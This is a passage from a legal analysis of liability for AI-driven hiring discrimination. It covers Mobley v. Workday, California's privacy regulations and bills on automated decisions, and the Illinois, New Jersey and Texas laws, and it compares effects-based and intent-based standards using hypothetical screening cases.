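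Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Judge Lin considered the alleged use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" a common policy. Differences in applicants' qualifications didn't matter at this stage, because the alleged injury was the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms.

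The case could be very large. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the relevant period, according to Byte Back. Finding the applicants was difficult because Workday didn't want to disclose its customers. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court proposed that people type in the names of the employers they had applied to instead of choosing from a list. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

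### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Workday had argued that they can't, because Congress once considered an amendment expressly allowing applicants' claims and didn't pass it. Two federal appeals courts have held that the act doesn't give applicants such a claim, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Neither decision binds Lin, but Workday could raise the point on appeal. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an employment lawyer's account of the order, is therefore too dismissive in treating Workday's argument as hopeless.

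Lin also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint didn't allege that the tools could detect either condition. She dismissed the California claims of plaintiffs from other states but let them add facts connecting their claims to California.

They did, and on 22 June she let those claims proceed. Workday is based in California and allegedly took part in the discrimination from there, so California law could apply even to people elsewhere who sought jobs outside the state. At a hearing that month, she had called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

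The June ruling also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it.

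Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools don't make hiring decisions and consider only job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That doesn't answer the claim about proxies such as career gaps. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the results of those tests would be much better evidence than its statement.

### Can applicants sue as a group?

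On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built and trained the features on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the collective.

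These arguments are stronger now than they were in 2025, because the plaintiffs must support their allegations with evidence. Suppose Spotlight gives high ratings to 40% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older applicants at one employer, but to 30% of both groups at another. A single trial couldn't settle both employers' cases unless the plaintiffs showed that something common to the software caused the disparity. An automated rejection email is also weak evidence, because an employer can send one to everyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence.

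But breaking up the collective would leave many applicants with claims too small to justify the cost of statistical experts. A hearing on Workday's request is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Until then, the main issues stand as follows:

| Issue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be an employer's agent under federal law? | Yes, according to Lin, though her ruling doesn't bind other courts |
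| Was Workday in fact its customers' agent? | Alleged, and Workday denies making hiring decisions |
| Can job applicants bring age claims based on disparate impact? | Yes, according to Lin, but two appeals courts disagree |
| Can California law protect applicants in other states? | Yes, if Workday took part in unlawful conduct from California |
| Did the software disadvantage a protected group? | Alleged and denied |
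| Can the applicants sue together? | Provisionally for the age collective, undecided for the proposed classes |

### From vendors to model providers

Neither *Raines* nor *Mobley* involves a company whose only role was to supply a general-purpose model. Suppose a hospital in Fresno buys hiring software from a vendor. For each application, the software sends the résumé and instructions to a model provider, receives a score out of 100, and rejects anyone who scores below 50. The vendor has a contract to screen the hospital's applicants, so it is likely the hospital's agent under *Raines* and the regulations.

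A rejected applicant could argue that the model's provider is also an agent of the employer. The vendor's software only compares a number with 50, while the model evaluates the résumé. FEHA covers agents who act "directly or indirectly", and courts must interpret it liberally. The policy behind *Raines* also supports her argument, because if the bias comes from the model's training, the provider may be the only company that can remove it at the source, and a single correction could help applicants at thousands of employers.

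The provider's best argument is that it doesn't act on the hospital's behalf. Its contract is with the vendor, and it may not know that the hospital exists. The vendor chose the criteria and the cut-off, whereas U.S. Healthworks allegedly used its own questionnaire. Jenkins also assumed that an agent would usually perform a "narrowly defined task" under a contract that made its share of the fault easy to determine. A provider whose model also writes code and translates letters doesn't fit that description.

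The provider could add that its model is a tool, like the spreadsheet in Lin's ruling. That comparison works if the instructions are to reject anyone without a nursing licence, because the model only applies the hospital's rule. It works less well if the instructions are to rate how good a nurse each applicant would be, because the model must then work out what makes a good nurse. Even so, using a product to make a judgement isn't the same as delegating the judgement to the company that made the product. Workday is easier to describe as an agent because it runs the platform on which employers receive and reject applications.

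The provider probably has the better argument in the Fresno case. Its position would be much weaker if it sold the hospital its own recruiting product and agreed to rank applicants, because it would then be doing the vendor's job. A contract that banned hiring decisions would help the provider show that nobody had engaged it to screen applicants. The council removed developers from the text, but this gives providers only limited help because the definition of an agent still depends on what a company does, not what it calls itself.

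If the vendor sent the provider convincing evidence that the scores unlawfully excluded women, and the provider kept supplying scores for the same purpose, an applicant could also argue that the provider knowingly aided and abetted discrimination. The provider might reply that a disparity isn't unlawful until the hospital has had a chance to justify it. Under the regulations, merely failing to prevent discrimination isn't aiding and abetting unless preventing it is part of the company's normal business duties.

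Lin's June ruling increases providers' potential liability because several of the largest have their headquarters in California. If a court treated one of them as an employer's agent, an applicant rejected by a hospital in Ohio might be able to sue the provider under California law.

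## California's privacy rules and its bills on automated decisions

California's employment regulations give a rejected applicant grounds to sue over a biased screening tool, but they don't require the employer to tell her that it used one. Regulations from the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), partly address this. From 1 January 2027, they will require many companies to notify people before software makes an important decision about them, and in some cases to offer an opt-out or an appeal. Companies must also assess the risks of such systems, and this duty can also cover companies that train them. But the rules on decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. Broader bills failed in 2024, 2025 and 2026, although a narrower law on firing and discipline passed in September 2026.

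### Which businesses and decisions count

The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), so they apply only to companies the act covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the act covers a company that meets any of three thresholds: annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. "Consumers" include job applicants and employees. The act excludes government bodies and many nonprofits. A landlord with 12 employees has duties under Colorado's new law but would probably have none under California's rules.

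CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to "significant decisions", which are those that provide or deny someone financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, work, or pay. Colorado's list also includes insurance and essential government services.

Colorado's law also covers some pricing decisions. If a bank's staff approve a loan and software alone sets the interest rate, California's rules probably don't apply to the rate, because the software has neither provided nor denied the loan. Colorado's could apply if the rate was high enough to materially limit the borrower's access.

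### When a human is involved

California defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. A business does the latter when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer's involvement to count, she must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
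- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A manager who approves a list she can't change fails the third condition, and one who never opens the applications fails the second. Spreadsheets and databases are exempt unless they replace human decision-making, so the exemption doesn't cover a spreadsheet formula that alone determines who is dismissed.

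Suppose a grocery chain with annual revenue of $300 million uses the same software to score applicants for jobs in Denver and Sacramento. Each job attracts 400 applicants. Colorado's law applies if the score materially influences the decision, so the two states can treat the same tool differently:

| How the chain uses the scores | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| A trained recruiter reads all 400 applications and can overrule the scores, but they affect whom she rejects | Covered | Not covered |
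| The software rejects the lowest 300 and a recruiter reads the other 100 | Covered | Covered for the 300 rejections |
| A recruiter approves the software's choices without reading the applications | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter makes her choices before seeing the scores and doesn't change them | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Even if the recruiter reads every application, the scores might still determine the outcome in dozens of close cases. The chain's Denver applicants would have their rights under Colorado's law, but its Sacramento applicants would get no notice, opt-out or explanation under California's privacy rules. California's employment regulations would still protect them from discrimination.

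California's test gives the chain a reason to involve a person, because having someone review the rejections would free it from the rules on notice, opt-outs and access. If the software rejects 300 Sacramento applicants, a recruiter could read their applications in 15 hours at three minutes each. Applicants would benefit if she caught mistakes, but people often defer to a score, and the regulations don't require her to disagree with it. An investigator might learn more about her review from the system's logs. A recruiter who got through 400 applications in 20 minutes spent three seconds on each, too little time to analyze them.

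### Notice, opt-out and appeal

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people by the time it collects the information the system will process. The notice must explain the business's specific purpose for using the system, which categories of information affect the output, how the business uses the output, and how it will make the decision for people who opt out. Colorado requires businesses to disclose much less before a decision.

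Someone who opts out is entitled to a decision made another way. If the system has already started processing their information, the business has up to 15 business days to stop and must tell its service providers to stop too. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output and consider any information the person submits. Colorado requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable, a limit California doesn't place on these appeals.

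However, many job applicants will be unable to opt out or appeal. An employer can refuse both options if it uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system "works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate". Similar exceptions cover admission to schools and colleges, and decisions about pay or the assignment of work. The employer must still give notice and state which exception it is using.

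This exception applies only if the system doesn't discriminate, whether or not the employer has tested it. Suppose the grocery chain's software passes women at 65% of the men's rate and the chain can't justify the difference. The chain would not have qualified for the exception, so it would have broken the rules every time it refused an opt-out. Employers that rely on the exception have a good reason to test their software, but the regulations don't specify a method, threshold or schedule.

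A rejected applicant could not calculate the pass rates herself. She also could not sue under the CCPA, which lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. She could send the agency a sworn complaint, and the agency would then have to tell her what action, if any, it had taken or planned.

### Asking for an explanation

People can also ask a business how it used ADMT in a decision about them. The business must explain the purpose, the system's logic, its output for that person and how the output affected the decision, but can withhold trade secrets. A business in California only has to answer people who ask, while a company in Colorado must write to everyone who receives an adverse decision.

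The explanation may include "the parameters that generated the output". This suits a formula with ten weighted criteria much better than a large language model, whose billions of parameters would mean nothing to an applicant. The employer could instead describe the applicant's score, the cut-off and its instructions to the model. The applicant would then know how the process worked, but not why the model scored her 48 rather than 70.

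### Risk assessments

The duty to assess risks began a year earlier than the rules on notices and opt-outs. It applies to several activities, including using ADMT for a significant decision. It also applies when a company uses automated processing to infer an applicant's or employee's ability, reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, even if a human makes the final decision. The grocery chain would probably need an assessment if it used software to infer applicants' reliability from their facial expressions in video interviews.

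The main dates are:

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Assess a new activity | Before it begins, from 1 January 2026 |
| Notices, opt-outs or appeals, and access for ADMT | 1 January 2027 |
| Assess an activity that began before 2026 and continues | 31 December 2027 |
| Send the agency information on assessments from 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| Send information on later assessments | 1 April of the following year |

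If the chain has used its software since 2024, it must start giving notices a year before its deadline for assessing the software's risks.

An assessment weighs the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of the activity. The business must identify its specific purpose, the information it will process, where that information comes from, how long the business will keep it and who else will receive it. If the business uses ADMT for a significant decision, it must also describe the system's logic, including any assumptions or limitations, and how it will use the output. It must identify benefits, harms and safeguards, and record whether it will go ahead with the activity. Someone with a say in that decision must approve the assessment.

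Unlawful discrimination is one of the harms that a business "may consider" in an assessment, so the chain could complete one without comparing results for men and women. The stated goal of the assessments is to restrict or prohibit an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the rules on assessments don't expressly forbid a company from continuing such an activity.

The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose that creates new harms. It must keep assessments for at least five years.

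A business automatically sends the agency only the number of assessments it has made, the types of activity and the categories of personal information involved. A senior executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business has done the assessments. The agency or the attorney general can require the business to provide a full report within 30 days, but the regulations don't require the business to publish it.

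The company has to identify harms and their causes, but the regulations don't require even the full report to include them. A regulator investigating the chain might therefore receive a description of its safeguards without the analysis of discrimination that led to them. This makes California's assessments weaker evidence of bias than New York City's audits, though California's cover far more kinds of decisions.

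### When model providers have duties

The regulations also affect companies that build systems. A business must conduct a risk assessment if it processes personal information that it intends to use to train ADMT for a significant decision, or to train facial-recognition or emotion-recognition technology. "Intends to use" includes permitting others to use the information or technology in this way, and advertising or marketing such use.

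A model provider that allowed customers to automate significant decisions would have a weak argument that it trained its model for general use and not for those decisions. xAI's business terms, for example, don't expressly forbid customers from automating them. The regulations leave unclear whether failing to forbid a use counts as allowing it. If it does, xAI would need to assess any training for Grok that uses personal information. A provider that banned the use of its model for significant decisions in all its terms would have a good argument that it needed no assessment for this purpose.

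The CCPA's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, which could exempt much of the text that providers collect from the web. Users' private conversations and the résumés they upload would be harder to exclude.

Even if a provider had to assess its training, the assessment might include little about hiring. Only businesses that use ADMT for a significant decision must describe the system's logic and outputs. The provider could consider discrimination among the possible harms, but it would not have to test how its model scores job applicants.

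A business that makes ADMT available to another business for a significant decision must also supply "all facts available" that the other business needs for its own risk assessment. This requirement applies only to ADMT trained using personal information and, unlike the rules on notices and access, has no exception for trade secrets. But, as in Colorado, a company that has never tested its system for bias has no test results to provide.

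If a model provider sold a lender a model to approve loans automatically, it would probably have to tell the lender the model's known assumptions and limitations. If a vendor instead built a résumé filter on the model and sold it to the grocery chain, the vendor would have to give the chain this information. The provider probably wouldn't have to tell anyone, because it supplied only the vendor, which makes no hiring decisions. The vendor might know little about how the provider trained the model, and the regulations don't expressly require it to ask. Colorado's draft rule for midstream developers would require them to ask.

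The supplier's duty also depends on how the chain uses the software, which the supplier may not be able to see. While a recruiter properly reviews every application, the software isn't ADMT and the supplier doesn't have to give the chain any facts under this provision. If the chain later lets the software reject people automatically, the duty applies. To be sure of complying, a supplier would have to ask its customers how they make decisions, or give all of them the same information.

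### What the agency cut

The agency first invited comments in February 2023 and published a formal proposal in November 2024. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined ADMT to include technology that "substantially" facilitated human decision-making. That definition could have covered the scores the chain's recruiter reads alongside each application. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* describes further rules for extensive profiling, behavioural advertising and training.

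The proposed rules would have affected model providers more clearly than the final rules do. They would have required an assessment for training AI that was capable of certain uses, including operating large language models. Under the final rules, the requirement depends on whether the business intends or permits the AI to be used for significant decisions. This gives providers more control over their obligations, because they can change their terms more easily than their models' capabilities.

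CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and was interfering with efforts by the legislature and governor to regulate ADMT. It also criticised the agency's economic impact assessment. The argument about authority was weaker against the core rules, because the CCPA specifically requires the agency to regulate access to ADMT and opt-outs from it. The argument was stronger against rules on training AI for uses unrelated to any decision about a consumer.

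The agency published a narrower version in May 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had joined business and civil-society groups in lobbying over the rules. The agency's board approved the rules 5–0 in July 2025, after removing references to artificial intelligence and behavioural advertising.

One commenter warned that deleting "artificial intelligence" would let companies claim their AI systems were exempt. The CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition of ADMT. The agency was right, since a language model that rejects applicants uses computation to process personal information. Applicants lost much more when the agency removed technology that only assists a human decision from the definition.

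### Assembly Bill 1018

In 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried to write broader duties into statute with AB 2930, which would have required developers and deployers to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. The bill covered only tools that a company had specifically developed or modified for consequential decisions, so it would not have applied to an ordinary general-purpose model. Legislators narrowed it to employment in August, and it died without a final Senate vote.

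Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 the following February, sponsored by a service workers' union and TechEquity Action. The bill would have required companies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision, and to let them correct or appeal the result. Developers would have had to check their systems for bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). An earlier version, summarised in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), would also have required developers to give deployers a summary of their impact assessments and the attorney general an unredacted copy on request.

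The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025 (Senate Rules Committee, *AB 1018*, 2025). On 12 September, hours before the session ended, Bauer-Kahan held it over until 2026, which gave her time to negotiate with Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). Samantha Gordon of TechEquity argued that testing for bias and telling people about AI were basic protections (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *1018 Legislative Update*, 2025).

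By 28 August 2026 the bill no longer required developers to carry out testing. A developer would have had to provide instructions for each use it approved, explain whether customers could fine-tune the system, and give them the technical information they needed to comply. The bill still defined disparate impact, but it no longer contained the duties that would have relied most on that definition. It closely resembled Colorado's 2026 law, although it would also have let a person ask which key parameters disproportionately affected the outcome.

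The August text excluded a generative AI system if it was "not intended or advertised" for profiling people in consequential decisions. This exclusion could have covered a general writing assistant but not a model sold for screening tenants. Like Colorado's chatbot exclusion, the bill left unclear whether an employer's intention would also count if it asked a general chatbot to rank applicants.

The version of AB 1018 that reached the Senate floor therefore required much less of developers than the one their industry had helped stop in 2025. The Senate still did not pass it before the session ended, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The hospitals had opposed the bill as part of a coalition, and a late amendment had already exempted some health-care organisations.

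California did enact two other bills on AI audits in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification organisations. The framework could make auditors easier to find and compare, but it is not a substitute for AB 1018's earlier requirement that developers look for bias.

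### From SB 7 to SB 947

The legislature had more success with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill would also have required employers to notify employees and job applicants in writing when using AI in employment decisions.

Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on 13 October 2025, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). He said its restrictions were too broad and that the new privacy regulations already covered some of the same uses. Fisher Phillips (2025) quotes his objection that employers would have to give notice about "the most innocuous tools", such as scheduling software.

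His objection to those notices was reasonable, since a worker gains little from learning that software prepared the work schedule. But the privacy regulations were a poor substitute for the rest of the bill. They don't cover a tool whose recommendation a manager properly reviews, and they allow a company to fire someone by software alone if it gives notice and offers an appeal.

A narrower successor, SB 947, dropped the requirement for notice before a decision. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions had said their support for any presidential campaign would depend on a package of nine AI bills, of which Newsom signed seven.

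From 1 July 2027, an employer in California can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this as the country's only such state ban. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system, a human must corroborate its output. The employer must also notify the employee afterwards and, if she asks, describe the data about her that it used. It can't use a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then take action against them for it.

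Suppose a warehouse's software flags an employee for dismissal because her packing rate has fallen. Her manager would need to check the flag against other evidence, which might show that a conveyor belt had broken. If the manager properly analysed all the relevant information and had the authority to keep her, the decision would not involve automated decision-making technology under the privacy regulations. She would then have no right to appeal under them, but she would still receive the notice required by SB 947.

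Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions let workers sue and obtain the last 12 months of their data. The final act gives them only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a $500 penalty per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Earlier versions also covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing a gig worker from an app, but legislators removed that provision and replaced "worker" with "employee".

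CalChamber still opposed the bill, arguing that its broad definitions and undefined standards would make it hard to comply with. Employers may indeed struggle to tell whether they relied "primarily" on software when it supplied one of several reasons for a dismissal. SB 947 places its duties on employers, so a company that supplies only the software or the underlying model does not have to test it for bias or help an employer explain its output.

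## Liability for effects or for intent in Illinois, New Jersey and Texas

The laws in Illinois, New Jersey and Texas have fewer procedural requirements than those in Colorado and California, and mainly determine when a company is liable for discrimination by software. In Illinois and New Jersey, an employer can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination, but its ban applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, including model providers.

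### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois HB 3773 on 9 August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, *Public Act 103-0804*, adds three rules to the Illinois Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected class, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. They must also give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

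The act applies to almost any employer with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks a year. Its definition of AI includes generative AI, so it covers a manager who asks a chatbot to rank five résumés. Burke Law's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026) gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples.

The wording leaves some doubt about who can sue and how an employer can defend itself. The ban on discriminatory effects protects "employees", which the Human Rights Act defines without mentioning ordinary job applicants. But the ban covers recruitment and hiring, which would make little sense if it protected only people who already had jobs. The ban also doesn't mention business necessity, but an employer would argue that a justified disparity isn't "discrimination", and a court would probably agree. Otherwise, software that checked for a nursing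 licence could be unlawful whenever a smaller share of one group held one.

The zip-code ban is also unclear. It plainly covers an employer that uses zip codes to avoid hiring Black applicants, but it may not cover one that uses them to estimate commuting times. An employer can probably use zip codes to estimate applicants' race for a bias test, because the ban concerns employment decisions, not tests of those decisions, though a literal reading could prohibit this.

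The act leaves the details of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. The department's *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), published on 15 May, would have required notice whenever an AI system's output "influences or facilitates" an employment decision. Employers would have had to name the system's developer, product and vendor, and describe its purpose and the data it used. They would also have had to put this information in job postings, notify current employees every year and keep records for three years. In a case like Mobley's against Workday, such notices would have helped applicants learn which employers used the software.

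The department withdrew the proposal on 2 June, saying it needed to work with other state agencies, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). It gave no new timetable, and none had been reported as of early December. Employers must still give notice, but must decide for themselves when and how.

HB 3773 places its duties on employers. The withdrawn rules would have extended the notice requirements to an employer's agents, meaning third parties that act on its behalf "to exercise control over the employer's actions". Seyfarth thought this definition could include some technology vendors. The definition probably wouldn't have included a model provider that only returned scores to a vendor.

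People can enforce the Human Rights Act by filing an administrative charge or a lawsuit in state court (Crowell & Moring, *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update*). As of early December, there are no reports of either under HB 3773. As in New York City, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

### New Jersey

New Jersey applied its existing Law Against Discrimination to automated tools through the Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). The Division proposed the rules in June 2024 and adopted them on 5 November 2025, and they took effect on 15 December. The law firm Jackson Lewis says the rules codify obligations that employers already had.

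Under the rules, a practice has a disparate impact if it "actually or predictably" has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected class. Someone can therefore challenge a tool that an employer has approved or announced but not yet used. The burden of proof shifts in the same three steps as under Title VII. At the second step, the employer must show that the practice is necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest", which in employment means showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with a legitimate business necessity.

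Both sides need empirical evidence. An applicant could use selection rates by sex as evidence, but she can't prove her case just by naming women the employer rejected and men it hired. In housing, the landlord must also prove, at the third step, that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

*New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) reports that the third step is also easier for a job applicant to meet than under Title VII. The Division had proposed to require an equally effective alternative, as federal law generally does, but the final rules require only one that would achieve the same interest.

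The rules define an automated employment decision tool as one that aims to "automate, aid, or replace" human decision-making, so they cover a tool that scores applicants even if a recruiter makes the final choice. In one example, a tool based on a mostly white and male workforce might give a lower score to a résumé that lists "women's field hockey" instead of "football". Under the rules, an employer's use of an inadequately tested tool may also have a disparate impact, but failing to test is not a violation in itself.

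Like California, New Jersey has adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines, so they should still apply there if the EEOC withdraws them. New Jersey applies them to every characteristic its law protects, including age, which the federal version doesn't cover.

An employer that relies on a vendor's product must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that it complies with the law. The rules don't list these steps, but an employer could start by asking for the vendor's test results and calculating its own selection rates. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that a company may still be liable if its reasonable steps fail. The rules apply to employers, landlords, lenders, employment agencies and others covered by the main prohibitions of the Law Against Discrimination, but don't name software vendors or model providers.

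### Texas

Texas legislators began with HB 1709, which would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems extensively, but passed a much narrower bill, HB 149 (Ferraro and Saber, *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, 2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025 (Davis Polk, *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. The provision exempts insurers already subject to insurance discrimination laws, as well as the developers of their systems. Federally insured banks count as complying if they follow banking law.

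Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149. The office must run a website for consumer complaints, and it can demand information from a company after a single complaint. It can ask for a system's purpose, the types of data used to train it, performance metrics and known limitations. Ferraro and Saber give the example of a Texas company that offers another firm's language model, where one complaint about the model could lead to demands to both companies.

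Job applicants may not be able to start this process. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context and excludes anyone acting in an "employment context". A rejected tenant could clearly use the website, but the attorney general might need another basis for investigating a complaint about hiring software.

If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to fix it, document the correction and change its policies. If it does so, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

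A company also has a defence if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. A second defence applies if the company discovered the violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. Unlike the defence in Colorado's 2024 act, this second defence doesn't expressly require the company to correct the violation. It fits oddly with a ban on intentional conduct, because a company shouldn't normally need a test to discover its own purpose. But it could help a large company that finds that one manager deliberately configured a tool to discriminate.

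HB 149 also overrides local rules on AI, so Houston couldn't adopt a bias-audit law like New York City's.

Texas can also sue model providers under other laws. On 23 October 2026, it sued OpenAI under its deceptive trade practices laws, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

### An unplanned disparity in three states

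Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's résumé screener, built on a general-purpose model, to hire warehouse supervisors in Chicago, Newark and Houston. In each city, 600 people under 40 and 400 people aged 40 or over apply. The screener passes 300 of the younger applicants (50%) and 120 of the older ones (30%), an impact ratio of 0.60. Most of the gap arises because the screener gives extra points for qualifications earned in the past ten years. Nobody at the retailer, the vendor or the model provider wanted to exclude older workers.

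In Illinois, a rejected applicant aged 55 could bring a claim against the retailer. She would have to show that it used AI with a discriminatory effect, and the retailer would try to justify the extra points. State law is especially important for her because *Kleber v. CareFusion*, which binds federal courts in Illinois, bars job applicants from bringing federal age claims based on disparate impact.

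In Newark, the applicant could use the pass rates to meet her initial burden, and the retailer would then need evidence that recent qualifications predict success as a supervisor. Suppose that removing the extra points lowers the share of hires who perform well from 80% to 78%, but raises the older applicants' pass rate to 42% and the impact ratio to 0.84. New Jersey's rules require only that an alternative achieve the same interest, so the applicant would have a good chance of winning. If the alternative had to be equally effective, the retailer could argue that this one falls short by two percentage points.

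In Houston, the attorney general would have to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as acting "because of", not merely "in spite of", the harm to a group. If a Texas court used that standard, the retailer could learn of the gap, keep the extra points to save time, and still not violate HB 149. The pass rates could still support other evidence, such as an email asking the vendor to favour "digital natives".

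The Houston applicant could rely on older laws, but under the Texas Labor Code, courts must follow federal interpretations when deciding whether an age-based disparate-impact claim is available. She would then face the same dispute over applicants' rights that Workday has raised in Mobley's case.

| | Illinois | New Jersey | Texas (HB 149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring the case | The applicant or the state | The applicant or the state | Only the attorney general |
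| What they must prove | AI had a discriminatory effect | A disparate impact, then a less discriminatory alternative if the retailer justifies the practice | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Is the retailer liable? | Probably, unless it can justify the extra points | Probably | No, without evidence of intent |
| Is the vendor liable? | Probably not under HB 3773 | Uncertain, because the rules don't name vendors | No, without evidence of intent |
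| Is the model provider liable? | No, because it isn't the employer | Probably not | No, without evidence of intent |

If the retailer had instead told the model to reject everyone over 50, the retailer could be liable in all three states. In Texas, the model provider could defend itself by showing that another company had used its system in a prohibited way. A provider would therefore be liable under HB 149 mainly if it had itself intended to discriminate, which a company selling one model to thousands of customers has little reason to do.

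### The case for each standard

The main argument for liability based on effects is that most discrimination by software is unplanned. The older applicants lost the same opportunities they would have lost if a manager had deliberately excluded them. An effects standard also gives the retailer a reason to check its pass rates, because it can be liable for the gap even if it doesn't know about it. In Texas, the retailer could safely leave the tool unchecked. Testing the tool would hardly worsen its position, since the result alone wouldn't prove intent, but HB 149 gives it little reason to act on what it finds.

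Supporters of an intent standard worry that companies will try to balance their results by group. AP's *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit* reports a similar objection from conservative critics, who think federal workforce data encourage regulators to blame discrimination for any imbalance. An employer that evens out its results by race to avoid such suspicion risks committing disparate treatment. New Jersey's rules may add to this concern because they allow an interest in diversity to justify a practice with a disparate impact. The Justice Department objected on equal-protection grounds to a diversity exception in Colorado's 2024 act.

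An intent standard is also more predictable, because a company knows its own purposes better than it can know how its software will affect every group at every customer. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) quotes Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, praising the bill for its focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". But HB 149 doesn't cover unintended disparities in hiring, which are also real harms. The deliberate discrimination it does cover was mostly illegal already. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) makes the same point about the law's prohibitions in general.

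For hiring software, the case for an effects standard is stronger. The retailer could remove the extra points for everyone. The pressure to balance results is greater when every useful criterion produces a disparity, and how strong that pressure is then depends on how much evidence courts require to justify the criteria.

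## Who owes what when a general-purpose model screens job applicants

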